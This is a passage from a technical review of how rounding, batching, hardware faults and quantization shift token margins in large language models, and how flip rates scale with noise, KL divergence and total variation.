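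The proof in *TTrace* covers only untrained layers, and training could make layers more sensitive. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tested a trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They perturbed a token's embedding and followed the change through the network. The change grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. The same happened in Phi-4-mini. So an error that enters once at the start doesn't keep growing exponentially with depth in these models.

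They also calculated how each component responds to small changes. Attention and the feed-forward blocks can both enlarge a change in the most sensitive direction. Without its learned weights, RMSNorm responds to a small change in its input x according to the matrix

J = (√*d* / ‖x‖) · (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²),

where I is the identity matrix. The second factor removes the part of the change that points along x, since making a vector longer doesn't affect its normalised version. The first factor divides what remains by the root mean square of x, so the same disturbance matters less in a longer residual stream.

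### Changes near the rounding scale

Islam and colleagues studied much smaller changes to the embeddings and found that these either vanish or set off an "avalanche" in the early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, running in FP32, they distinguish three regimes by the size of the change:

- **Constant:** Below about 10⁻¹⁰, the change is usually lost to rounding, and the final activation vector stays identical in every bit.
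- **Chaotic:** Slightly above that, the change alters how some numbers round, and those differences spread. The size of the result no longer depends much on the direction of the original change.
- **Signal-dominated:** For much larger changes, such as 0.1, the effect of the change itself outweighs the rounding. Sensitive directions then produce larger effects than insensitive ones.

The largest input change that left the output identical averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ across all 4,096 directions tested. It varied little between directions, although without rounding the ratio of output change to input change would have ranged from 615 in the most sensitive direction to almost zero in the least sensitive. BF16 moved the regimes to larger changes and FP64 moved them to smaller ones, but neither removed them.

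Islam and colleagues measured the "avalanche" effect as the change in the output divided by the change in the input, so a large value doesn't require a large change in the output. If an input change of 10⁻¹⁰ moves the final activation by 10⁻⁴, the ratio is a million. In their sweeps of tiny changes, the average ratio over successive steps reached 8.8 million for Llama, while the median was zero because most steps had no effect. The activation vector moved by at most 0.015. The margin in that experiment averaged 0.535 nats and never fell below 0.504. In the other three combinations of model and dataset, the average and smallest margins were equal to four decimal places.

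Jaca and colleagues found a similar floor at a coarser scale. In their FP16 runs, the disturbance inside the network was almost exactly proportional to the original perturbation until the perturbation fell below a certain size. Below that size, the disturbance stayed near 0.0005, the spacing of FP16 numbers between 0.5 and 1. Dividing this nearly constant disturbance by ever smaller input changes would give ever larger ratios.

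Islam and colleagues also removed much of the excess sensitivity by averaging. In the most sensitive direction, a single measurement gave a ratio above 900, although the theoretical maximum was 615. Averaging 10 runs with slightly different inputs lowered the ratio to about 600, so the excess came from rounding, not from the function the network computes. These results are consistent with those in *TTrace*, because rounding can make a network extremely sensitive to tiny changes while the resulting errors stay small.

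### Does the error grow from token to token?

A model that writes a long answer reuses thousands of slightly wrong cache entries. If their errors built up, later tokens would become less and less reliable. Chu and colleagues tested whether errors build up by generating text in a batch of eight and comparing each new cache entry with the one from a deterministic run. They aligned the results at the position of the first flip.

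Before the flip, the errors in the last layer stayed at a roughly constant level. At the flip, they jumped.

| Model | Key error before the flip | Jump in keys | Jump in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.37 | 60× | 82× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 41× | 44× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.37 | 12× | 17× |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 28× | 30× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.72 | 23× | 39× |

The difference between the two runs' keys and values jumps by a factor of 12 to 82 because the runs are processing different words from that position on, not because the rounding noise suddenly grew that much. Only measurements from before the flip provide evidence about accumulated noise.

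Chu and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the key errors before each flip. In all five models, the median slope was within 0.007 per token of zero. This limit is fairly loose, since a drift of 0.007 per token would add 0.7 over 100 tokens, as much as the existing error in some models. A repair experiment gives better evidence. Whenever a flip occurred, they replaced the cache entries at that position with those from the deterministic run, but left the accumulated noise in all the earlier entries. In the four models they tested, every output then matched the deterministic one, with an average of 0.93 to 2.35 repairs per text.

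One likely reason is that as long as both runs choose the same token, they start the next step from exactly the same embedding, so the rounding error in the previous token's residual stream doesn't carry over directly. Earlier errors can affect the new token only through the cache. Attention takes a weighted average of many cache entries, which partly cancels errors that point in different directions.

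Jaca and colleagues disturbed the prompt's embeddings once, whereas batching adds new noise at every step. They compared pairs of greedy runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their internal states stayed small or shrank. That distance jumped when the runs chose different tokens. The other 10% followed less regular patterns.

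They describe this as a sign of chaos, in which small differences normally grow exponentially. But exponential curves fitted their data poorly, because most of the separation happened in a single jump. They also say the "accumulated perturbation" eventually crosses a threshold. But the distance shrinks before the jump, which fits better with the disturbance staying small until the model reaches a decision with a small enough margin. Chu and colleagues' results for batching noise point to the same explanation.

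Jaca and colleagues also limited how many previous tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the outputs never diverged. With a very short window, they diverged almost immediately. With a medium window, the disturbed prompt often left the window before a flip occurred, and the outputs stayed identical from then on. With a long window, they diverged, but later. The disturbance therefore reaches later tokens through attention, and it can disappear once the model no longer attends to the text that contains it.

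### When a single number is badly wrong

Hardware faults are a different kind of noise. A high-energy particle or ageing silicon can invert one bit of a stored number or a calculation, which may change one value enormously and leave all the others intact. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected such faults into three models running in FP16 and measured the effect on the models' answers.

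Faults in the last three or four layers did the most damage. Without faults, the 32-layer Phi-3.5-mini answered 85.2% of the questions in a multiple-choice benchmark correctly. It scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in one of the first 29 layers, and between 80.2% and 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three. Huang and colleagues conclude that later layers correct some of the earlier errors, but early and middle faults still lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 5 for late ones.

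Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect with a software bug that selected the wrong embeddings. The errors were large in the first few layers and shrank in the later ones, which were working correctly. A fault near the output has fewer layers after it that could reduce it.

A fault's position within a layer also matters. In the last layer, faults did the least damage in the feed-forward block's first matrix multiplication, which expands the vector, and the most in its second, which shrinks it again. Huang and colleagues think that expansion spreads an error out while compression concentrates it. Another possible explanation is that the output of the second multiplication goes straight into the residual stream, while the output of the first passes through further steps.

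Faults in the KV cache lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points on average, but the effect varied greatly between layers. In Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy was 82.5% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.3% with faults in layer 9's.

The position of the flipped bit matters even more. In FP16, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into 32,768. If that value entered a residual stream with 3,072 entries of ordinary size, their root mean square would rise to about 590, and RMSNorm would shrink all the other entries almost to zero. On a yes-or-no reading benchmark, faults in this bit reduced Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy from 84% to 63%, while faults in any other bit left it above 80%.

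A format with less rounding noise can still be more vulnerable to faults. FP32 has much less rounding noise than FP16, but Huang and colleagues found that models recovered from faults better in FP16. BF16 was the most vulnerable of the formats they tested. It has eight exponent bits, like FP32, so flipping the highest exponent bit can turn 0.5 into a number with 39 digits.

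## How the flip rate depends on the size of the perturbation

BF16 rounding typically shifts a margin by less than a tenth of a nat, so most of the decisions it flips were already close to a tie. The number of flips therefore depends on both how large the shifts are and how common near-ties are.

Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions, and their margins have a density ρ of 0.1 per nat near zero. Then 0.6% of the decisions, or 600, have a margin below 0.06 nats. If a perturbation shifts every margin by 0.06 nats, upwards in half of the cases and downwards in the other half, 300 of these 600 decisions shift downwards and flip, so the flip rate is 0.3%. A perturbation twice as large would flip 600 decisions, because 1,200 have a margin below 0.12 nats and half of those would shift downwards.

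If the shifts vary in size, their average takes the place of the 0.06:

flip rate ≈ ρ · E|Δ| / 2,

where E|Δ| is the mean size of the margin shift, regardless of sign. Felicio derives this relation under three assumptions. Shifts go up as often as down, their size doesn't depend on the margin, and they are small compared with the range over which the density of margins stays roughly constant. The first assumption holds well for compression. Among decisions with a margin below 1 nat, 50.4% of the shifts were downwards in the median compressed or perturbed copy. The relation also leaves out flips in which a third token takes the lead.

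### Sharp thresholds and a linear average

The relation may seem to conflict with the Gaussian formula for a single decision, in which the flip probability falls very steeply as the margin grows. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), which studies noise deliberately added to the logits, gives the same formula and compares it with sampling at a temperature T, where the chance of picking the lower-scoring token falls as exp(−*g*/T) with the margin *g*. With a margin of 1 nat and both σ and T at 0.1, sampling picks the lower-scoring token about once in 22,000 draws, while Gaussian noise does so less than once in 100 billion.

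To get the average flip rate, multiply the single-decision probability by the density of margins and integrate over all margins from zero upwards:

ρ · ∫ Φ(−g / (√2·σ)) dg = ρ · √2·σ · ∫ Φ(−u) du = ρ·σ / √π.

The last integral equals 1/√(2π). The margin shift is the difference between two independent noise terms, so its standard deviation is √2·σ and its mean size is 2σ/√π. Half of that, multiplied by ρ, is ρ·σ/√π, so the two calculations agree exactly.

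The table shows what happens when the noise doubles, with ρ = 0.1.

| Margin (nats) | Flip probability, σ = 0.1 | Flip probability, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 3.9% |
| Average over all decisions | 0.56% | 1.13% |

Doubling the noise makes a flip nearly 200 times as likely at a margin of 0.5 nats but no more likely at an exact tie. The flip rate averaged over margins exactly doubles, because the curve of flip probability against margin keeps its shape and becomes twice as wide. This relation has no noise level below which flips stop, although Zhu and colleagues infer such a threshold from answers to medical questions.

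### Predicting how often texts diverge

Cooper and colleagues tested this account on three types of Nvidia GPU, the A100, L40S and H100. They ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four maths and science benchmarks, using greedy decoding, and recorded the margins at 2.6 million positions. The median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. About 1% of positions had margins below 0.1 nats, and about 1 in 10,000 had margins below 0.001 nats. Below 0.1 nats, the share of positions with a margin smaller than a given value was nearly proportional to that value, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat.

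In BF16, changing the GPU type shifted the margin by a median of 0.063 nats, and the models produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark. When the models kept their BF16 weights but computed in FP32, the median shift fell to 0.000018 nats between the A100 and L40S and 0.000036 nats between either of them and the H100, and at most 0.51% of problems diverged. The margins at the first differing token fell by a similar factor, from a median of 0.125 nats in BF16 to between 0.000011 and 0.000074 nats in FP32.

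To predict divergence, Cooper and colleagues took half the probability that a randomly drawn margin is smaller than a randomly drawn shift. For small shifts, this gives ρ·E|Δ|/2. If p is this flip probability per token and every token has the same independent chance of flipping, the probability that a text of L tokens contains at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

For ρ = 0.1 and a shift of 0.063 nats, the flip rate p is 0.1 × 0.063 / 2, or 0.32%. A 1,000-token text would contain about three flips if both runs kept to the same text, and the chance of at least one is 96%. With the FP32 shift of 0.000018 nats, p is 0.00009%, or about one flip per 1.1 million tokens.

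| Length of text (tokens) | Chance of divergence in BF16 | Chance of divergence in FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 0.009% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.9% |

The relation requires the mean shift, but these figures use the median. A few large shifts would raise the mean, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

Cooper and colleagues compared their predictions with the measured divergence in the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and arithmetic where any text diverged. The measured rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%, and the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. The agreement is good for a prediction with no fitted constant, but this is a weak test of the exact factor. In the 12 BF16 combinations, divergence is often so close to 100% that even a large error in p would barely change the prediction. The other six have very low rates, some based on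 a single problem. The overprediction might also occur because flips cluster in certain texts. The formula gives every token the same chance of flipping, so it would then predict that more texts diverge than actually do.

The position of the first flip gives another check on the flip rate. On a competition maths benchmark where outputs diverged on every problem, the first difference came after an average of 204 and 208 tokens for two of the models. If a flip is equally likely at every token, this implies a flip rate of about 0.5% per token.

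### Flip rates per token

Chu and colleagues measured per-token flip rates directly by comparing runs in batches of different sizes with a deterministic run. In five models, between 0.3% and 1.3% of decisions flipped.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 1.09% | 1.27% | 0.84% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
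| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.02% | 0.86% | 0.61% | 0.45% | 0.32% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 1.16% | 0.67% | 0.47% | 0.36% | 0.48% |

The share of margins they found below each threshold also gives a rough estimate of ρ. In Llama-3.2-1B, 1.22% of margins were below 0.25 nats, 2.62% below 0.5 and 4.90% below 1, so ρ is about 0.05 per nat and nearly constant up to 1 nat. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4.14% were below 0.5 nats, so ρ is about 0.08 per nat. At that density, a flip rate of 0.48% requires an average shift of about 0.12 nats. This is plausible, since the largest change among that model's top 50 logits had a median of 0.33 nats.

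The best way to test whether flips increase in proportion to the noise is to change the noise while keeping the model and text the same. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this in their batching experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, where only the number format varied. Of the 32,640 decisions, 320 flipped in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The noise was 7.9 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and flips were 7.1 times as common. With only 45 flips in FP16, chance could easily explain the difference between these ratios. The noise in FP32 was about 870 times smaller than in FP16, so the expected number of flips would be 0.05, which is consistent with finding none.

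In a separate FP16 run of the same model, all 62 flips occurred at margins below 0.05 nats, where only 4.3% of the decisions lay. No shift in that run exceeded 0.086 nats. The density of margins near zero was about 0.86 per nat, several times as high as in the models Cooper and colleagues tested. This model is small, and it was predicting encyclopedia text it had not generated, where several continuations are often plausible.

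The type of text matters more here than the size of the model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had no instruction training, and found that 79% and 81% of the margins they measured were below 4 nats. Chu and colleagues found that the share was 18.56% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems. The same noise can therefore cause very different flip rates in different uses.

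### Flips as a measure of compression

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips, answers that switch between correct and incorrect, as a measure of how far compression changes a large language model. They tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Felicio points to a 2021 precursor called "label loyalty", which researchers applied to compressed copies of BERT, an earlier language model.

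Their definition of a flip is narrower than a change in the top-ranked token, because it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those would have raised the counts by a further 20% to 40%. A flip rate by itself doesn't show whether a model got better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates flips that correct an answer ("leapfrogs") from flips that spoil one ("drops").

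Dutta and colleagues also found that KL divergence and flips had a rank correlation of 0.981 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. A rank correlation shows only that the two increase together, so it would be just as high if flips grew in proportion to the KL divergence, its square or its square root.

Felicio used the 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models to work out how the flip rate depends on the size of the perturbation. Each copy and its original processed the same text, drawn from five collections that included maths problems, exam questions and encyclopedia articles. The most direct test of the predicted flip rate, ρ·E|Δ|/2, used measured margins and shifts, with no fitted constant. The median ratio of the actual to the predicted flip rate ranged from 0.93 to 1.09 across the collections.

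The flip rate was also almost equal to the average total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. This is surprising because total variation at a single position is a poor predictor of whether the decision there flipped.

The case of two tokens explains why the averages agree. If the leader's margin is *g*, its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−*g*)), and a small margin shift changes that probability by

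p1 · p2 · |Δ|.

At a tie, a shift of 0.06 nats moves 1.5 percentage points of probability, while at a margin of 3 nats it moves only about 0.3 points. The factor p1·p2 integrates to ½ over all margins from zero upwards, so if the density ρ is constant, the average total variation is ρ·E|Δ|/2. This equals the flip rate, even though a perturbation moves a little probability at many positions and flips only a few of them.

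Real text differs from this case in two ways. Larger margins are less common, which lowers the ratio of total variation to flips, and tokens outside the top two also gain or lose probability, which raises it. Felicio found that the two effects largely cancel, because both are stronger in text with many plausible continuations.

The cancellation comes mainly from the original model's probabilities, not from the type of compression. Felicio simulated each copy by adding independent Gaussian noise to the original logits and matching the copy's KL divergence. The simulation predicted the ratio of flips to total variation with a median error of 3.2%. The copies' flip rates were a median of only 16% of the maximum that Felicio's proven bound allows for their total variation.

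### Why the square root of KL appears

For small changes in the logits, total variation and the shift in the margin grow in proportion to the size of the change, while KL divergence grows with the square of that size. In the earlier example with logits of 5.0, 4.9 and 2.0, adding 0.12 to the second logit gave a total variation of 0.030 and a KL divergence of 0.0018 nats. Adding 0.24 instead doubles the total variation to 0.060 and quadruples the KL divergence to 0.0072 nats.

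KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so for small changes KL grows with the square of their size. It is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities. If the flip rate grows in proportion to the size of the changes, it therefore grows with the square root of KL.

The measured flip rate grew roughly as KL to the power of 0.48 to 0.53, averaged within each collection of text. Felicio attributes the small departures from 0.5 to two opposing effects. Larger perturbations reach less common margins, which lowers the exponent, but they also move third-ranked tokens into first place more often, which raises it.

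Because the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a claimed reduction in KL divergence comes with a proportionally smaller reduction in flips. For example, Google's Gemma-3 models include versions trained to tolerate 4-bit quantization. Their KL divergence was 29% to 57% of that of models quantized after ordinary training, but their flip rate was 55% to 77% as high.

### Why KL doesn't carry over to other text

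Published KL figures are averages over many tokens, and the square root of an average can differ from the average of the square roots. For example, two texts of 100 tokens could both have an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. In the first, every token has a divergence of 0.01, so the average square root is 0.1. In the second, 10 tokens have a divergence of 0.1 and the others have none, so the average square root is 0.032. The second text would have about a third as many flips.

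Maths solutions resemble the second text, in that most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. In encyclopedia text, the divergence is spread more evenly across tokens. Most of the variation in the ratio of flip rate to √KL in Felicio's data came from taking the square root after averaging rather than before. That ratio ranged from 0.13 to 0.565, so a KL divergence of 0.01 nats could mean a flip rate from 1.3% to 5.7%.

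Felicio also checked how often each measure would rank two copies wrongly, using pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%.

| Pairs compared | KL ranks wrongly | Total variation ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and text collection | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different text collections | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and text collections | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence is thus reliable for comparing methods within one test, which fits the high correlation Dutta and colleagues found on MMLU. It is less reliable for comparing figures from different reports.

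These patterns mostly held on new data. Felicio registered predictions before generating a collection of Python programs, and the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight models. Three predictions about KL each failed in at least half of the models. In a second registered test with three new models, 37 of 38 copies that used real compressed formats had ratios within the earlier range. The relation was weaker for Mistral-Nemo on code, where the median ratio was 0.91.

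Speculative decoding is a practical test because its speed depends on how often two models agree. A small or compressed model drafts several tokens, and the full model keeps them up to the first one it would not have chosen. Under greedy decoding, every rejected draft token is a disagreement about the top-ranked token. Felicio predicted the share of accepted tokens from total variation with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL had an average error of 2.5% to 5.1% on maths and 18% to 22% on code.

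In a mixture-of-experts model, a router at each layer sends every token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts, so a small perturbation can also change which experts the model uses. In the two such models that Felicio tested, the median gap between the last expert chosen and the first one left out was only 0.05 to 0.08 nats. Holding the routing fixed removed 7% to 15% of the flips under 4-bit compression and 48% to 66% under 8-bit compression. But the ratio of flips to total variation stayed close to that of ordinary models.

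### Where the relation bends and saturates

A larger perturbation can flip decisions with larger margins, but there are fewer of these per nat of margin. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of margins below 4 nats is 4.5 times the share below 0.5 nats, although the threshold is eight times as high. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) shows how the range of affected margins widens as compression becomes coarser. The table compares four compressed versions of the model Clef-flash with a reference version, which gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions.

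| Format | Flips on questions below 0.7 | Highest reference probability at any flip |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 100% | 0.663 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 98% | 0.867 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 90% | 0.941 |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 86% | 0.969 |

A probability of 0.969 corresponds to a margin of at least 3.4 nats. Flips at such high confidence are rare. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports only 11 NVFP4 flips among the 18,125 questions on which the reference was at least 90% confident.

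In Felicio's data, the square-root relation held for KL divergences up to about 0.25 nats, a range that covers 8-bit to 5-bit weights and most 4-bit models. Above 1 nat, flips were about 1.2 times as common as the square root predicted. With 2-bit weights, KL reached 8 to 18 nats and 94% to 100% of decisions flipped, so the flip rate could hardly rise further. Total variation can't exceed 1 either, and it still predicted the flip rate fairly well with 2-bit weights. The number of flips per unit of total variation was 75% to 98% of its usual value.

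*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, proposes that the flip rate levels off much earlier. Compressing the KV cache to 8 bits changed about 40% of one model's tokens, and compressing the weights to 4 bits changed 42.8%. The collection suggests that once a perturbation exceeds the typical margin, contested decisions flip about half the time, whatever the source of the noise.

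Two similar flip rates are weak evidence for a general ceiling, since the two perturbations may have been about equally large. A limit of 50% makes sense for symmetric noise and only two candidate tokens, but a vocabulary contains many more. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* states that as Gaussian noise on the logits grows without limit, every token becomes equally likely to have the highest logit. The flip rate therefore approaches 100%, and Felicio's 2-bit models had flip rates close to that.

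The 42.8% figure is also high for 4-bit weights. At the median KL divergence that Felicio measured for simple 4-bit rounding, the flip rate would be about 4% to 19%. If the two versions in *What Broke & Why* each generated their own text, an earlier flip could have caused many of the disagreements.

### Measuring a flip rate

Suppose two runs of 1,000 tokens agree for the first 300 tokens, then continue with different sentences. A position-by-position comparison might count 700 disagreements, although only the first is clearly a flip caused by the perturbation. Teacher forcing avoids this by giving both runs the same fixed text. Chu and colleagues instead let the model write freely and counted only positions up to and including the first difference. This method needs no fixed text, but texts with many near-ties drop out early, so later positions come disproportionately from more stable texts.

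Sequence divergence, the share of texts with any difference, is separate from the flip rate and depends heavily on text length. Du and colleagues report that 49% to 100% of outputs differed between BF16 and FP16. This is compatible with flip rates of around 1% or less, because at a flip rate of 0.5% per token, half of all texts diverge within about 140 tokens. A method that shortens answers would therefore appear to make a model more stable. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested their training method, they checked that average answer length was nearly the same with and without it.

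An identity control repeats the reference run with nothing changed. If the repeat differs from the reference run, some of the apparent effect of a perturbation comes from ordinary variation between runs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty included this control in every measurement.

The control doesn't detect a change in the input. The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so a test that runs past midnight gives the model different text on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues found that up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs for this reason alone, and they fixed the date for all their reported tests. Comparing the exact input tokens of the two runs would show the difference.

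The opposite error is to find no noise because of an incidental detail of the setup. For example, batching noise disappeared at certain text lengths. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also got a misleading null result in BF16 on the Tesla T4, an older GPU that doesn't support the format natively. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the text length, batch size and hardware.

Exact ties in BF16 distort estimates of ρ. BF16 logits are so coarse that no margins fall between zero and the first rounding step, so extrapolating the density to zero fails. Felicio got a negative density, which is impossible, for 50 of 54 combinations of model and text. For Gemma-3-4B, the estimate was −0.012 per nat from BF16 logits and 0.097 after recomputing the logits in FP32.

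Repetitive text can also lead a researcher to greatly underestimate how many decisions a given compression changes in normal use. When Felicio had instruction-tuned models continue raw text with greedy decoding, some got stuck in loops. Nearly all of the Gemma outputs repeated more than half of their four-token sequences. The ratio of flips to √KL fell by a factor of ten on this text, so Felicio discarded it.

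Finally, tokens from the same text aren't independent observations. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty calculated uncertainty by resampling whole texts or questions, and compared training methods on the same questions. Felicio treated the 54 combinations of model and text, rather than the 802 copies, as the independent units because copies tested on the same model and text share the same margins.

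## Whether there is a noise level below which flips stop

An engineer who wants reproducible outputs can either reduce the noise until it no longer changes any decision or make the arithmetic identical in every run. Reducing the noise can eliminate flips only if they stop at some noise level above zero. Zhu and colleagues conclude that they do, because margins absorb small errors. They consider it enough to keep the error below a "divergence threshold", and think matching a reference run bit for bit is unnecessarily strict. Cooper and colleagues conclude that there is "no safe precision short of exactness", because a tenfold reduction in noise always leaves a tenth of the flips.

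Each decision has a threshold, since a shift smaller than its margin can't flip it. Across many decisions, the flip rate is proportional to the noise as long as some margins lie arbitrarily close to zero. A general threshold would therefore require an interval just above zero that contains no margins. Cooper and colleagues looked for small margins directly, at millions of tokens, while Zhu and colleagues counted changed answers to exam questions.

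### Flip curves on medical questions

Zhu and colleagues gave five models 200 questions from MedQA, a set of four-option US medical licensing questions. Each model reasoned step by step for up to 4,096 tokens and then gave a letter. An answer counted as flipped if the letter differed from the one in an FP32 run, or if only one of the two runs gave a readable answer.

To vary the noise, they ran each model in FP32 but cut every stored result to between 3 and 22 fraction bits. Together with BF16, FP16, TF32 and FP32, this gave 24 noise levels. They plotted each model's flip rate against the mean squared error just before the final matrix multiplication. They describe a "benign" regime, in which the answers stay the same, and a "catastrophic" regime, in which flips rise sharply once the error passes a critical value.

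Their larger test shows more precisely how flips depend on the error. They ran 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions on three types of GPU. They also tested their own method, HEAL, which combines the precision changes that cut Qwen3-14B's mean squared error 2,000-fold compared with FP16. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, and the last column divides the flip rate by it.

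| Arithmetic | Typical error per entry | Answers flipped | Percentage points per 0.001 of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.036 | 8.03% | 0.22 |
| FP16 | 0.0051 | 3.84% | 0.75 |
| TF32 | 0.0035 | 2.11% | 0.61 |
| HEAL, residual stream only | 0.0026 | 1.36% | 0.52 |
| HEAL, residual stream and attention | 0.0012 | 0.92% | 0.78 |
| HEAL, complete | 0.00011 | 0.07% | 0.61 |
| FP32 | 0.000013 | 0.01% | 0.79 |

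From FP32 to FP16, the error grew 400-fold and the flip rate grew roughly in proportion. The other four models behaved similarly. Between complete HEAL and FP16, the flip rate rose as the mean squared error to the power of 0.52 to 0.63, depending on the model. The exponent would be 0.5 if the flip rate were exactly proportional to the typical error. The FP32 flip rate is very uncertain, since 0.01% of 13,500 answers is only one or two answers.

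Zhu and colleagues also indicate roughly where they think the threshold lies. They say that even 1% of the BF16 squared error exceeds it, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.0036 for Qwen3-14B. They also say that the first version of HEAL, with an error of 0.0026, is back in the benign regime. But that version still flipped 1.36% of the answers, and TF32, whose error is very close to the supposed threshold, flipped 2.11%. Flips rose somewhat faster than the error between 0.0026 and the FP16 error of 0.0051, but the increase doesn't look like a surge.

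The curve flattens at the noisy end. BF16 has seven times the error of FP16 but only about twice the flips, probably because most BF16 texts already contain at least one changed token, so more noise can't make many more of them diverge. Noise well above the BF16 level could still cause a steep rise in flips, because at some point a model stops producing sensible text. That would be a limit on how much noise the model can tolerate, but it wouldn't mean that flips stop below it.

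Another of their experiments shows how easily a test can find no flips. They applied HEAL to models with 4-bit weights and compared each one with its own FP32 run on all 1,273 MedQA test questions. One compressed copy of Qwen3-32B had no flips, while another copy, compressed with a different method, had five.

The figures do support the weaker claim that a user can choose an acceptable flip rate and use enough precision to reach it. On an H100, Qwen3-14B took 42 milliseconds per token in BF16, 92 with HEAL and 547 in FP32. In a million such questions, about 80,000 BF16 answers would differ from the FP32 reference, compared with about 700 with HEAL. A rate of 700 in a million is acceptable for many uses, but it may not be for a regulator who needs an exact replay of one particular answer.

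### How a gradual decline can look like a cutoff

Zhu and colleagues also plotted the flip rate against the number of fraction bits and concluded that stability arrives well before the 23 bits of FP32. Each extra bit halves the rounding error, so this axis is logarithmic in the noise. Suppose that 4% of answers flip with 10 bits, close to the FP16 result for Qwen3-14B, and that the flip rate halves with every further bit. A test with 200 questions would then give these results:

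| Fraction bits | True flip rate | Expected flips in 200 questions | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 12 | 1% | 2 | 13% |
| 14 | 0.25% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 16 | 0.06% | 0.13 | 88% |
| 18 | 0.016% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 22 | 0.001% | 0.002 | 99.8% |

The measured curve would drop steeply and then stay at zero from about 14 bits, although the true rate never reaches zero. The same would happen on any graph with a logarithmic error axis. Flips also come in whole numbers, so the smallest nonzero rate measurable with 200 questions is 0.5%.

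Similarly, any finite set of token decisions has a noise level below which nothing flips, and that level falls as the set grows. If the density of margins near zero is ρ, the smallest margin among N decisions is typically about 1/(ρN). With ρ = 0.1 per nat, that is 0.0001 nats for 100,000 decisions and 0.00000001 nats for a billion. The typical FP32 shift is about 0.00002 nats, which lies between the two, so a test with 100,000 decisions would probably find no FP32 flips, while a service that generates a billion tokens would have about a thousand.

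Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty call FP32 a valid way to get deterministic outputs because none of their 32,640 decisions flipped. If those decisions were independent, zero flips would rule out only flip rates above about 0.009% at 95% confidence. At that rate, nearly 9% of 1,000-token texts would still diverge. The true rate is probably far lower because FP32 noise is so small, but the absence of flips in this sample is not enough to show that.

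### Could answers behave differently from tokens?

Whole answers might have near-zero margins less often than tokens do. But an answer that follows a long chain of reasoning has no single margin. It changes only if some token flips and the text after it leads to a different answer letter. Most changed texts may still end in the same letter, which would make answer flips much rarer than text divergence.

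But this only lowers the rate. If one in ten diverging texts ends in a different answer, the answer flip rate is a tenth of the divergence rate, and it still falls in proportion to the noise. A threshold would appear only if the tokens that flip under very small noise never affected the answer. With HEAL, about nine answers in 13,500 still changed for Qwen3-14B at an error 300 times smaller than BF16's, which suggests that these tokens sometimes do affect the answer.

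Zhu and colleagues examined some of the flips that remained at high precision. Many came from questions on which the model's output went back and forth between options, cast doubt on all of them, or looped without reaching an answer. They regard these flips as a sign of the model's limited ability and suggest measuring reproducibility on questions where the model is confident. That would lower the measured flip rate, perhaps to zero in a small test, by removing the near-ties. However, users also ask questions on which a model is unsure.

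Token margins show no sign of a gap near zero, since the FP32 flips that Cooper and colleagues recorded typically occurred at margins below 0.0001 nats. Felicio notes that a model with no fragile tokens would have no flips, but none of the models in these studies comes close to that.

Islam and colleagues found thresholds, but for changes to the input. An input change too small to alter how any number rounds has no effect, so the output can't flip.

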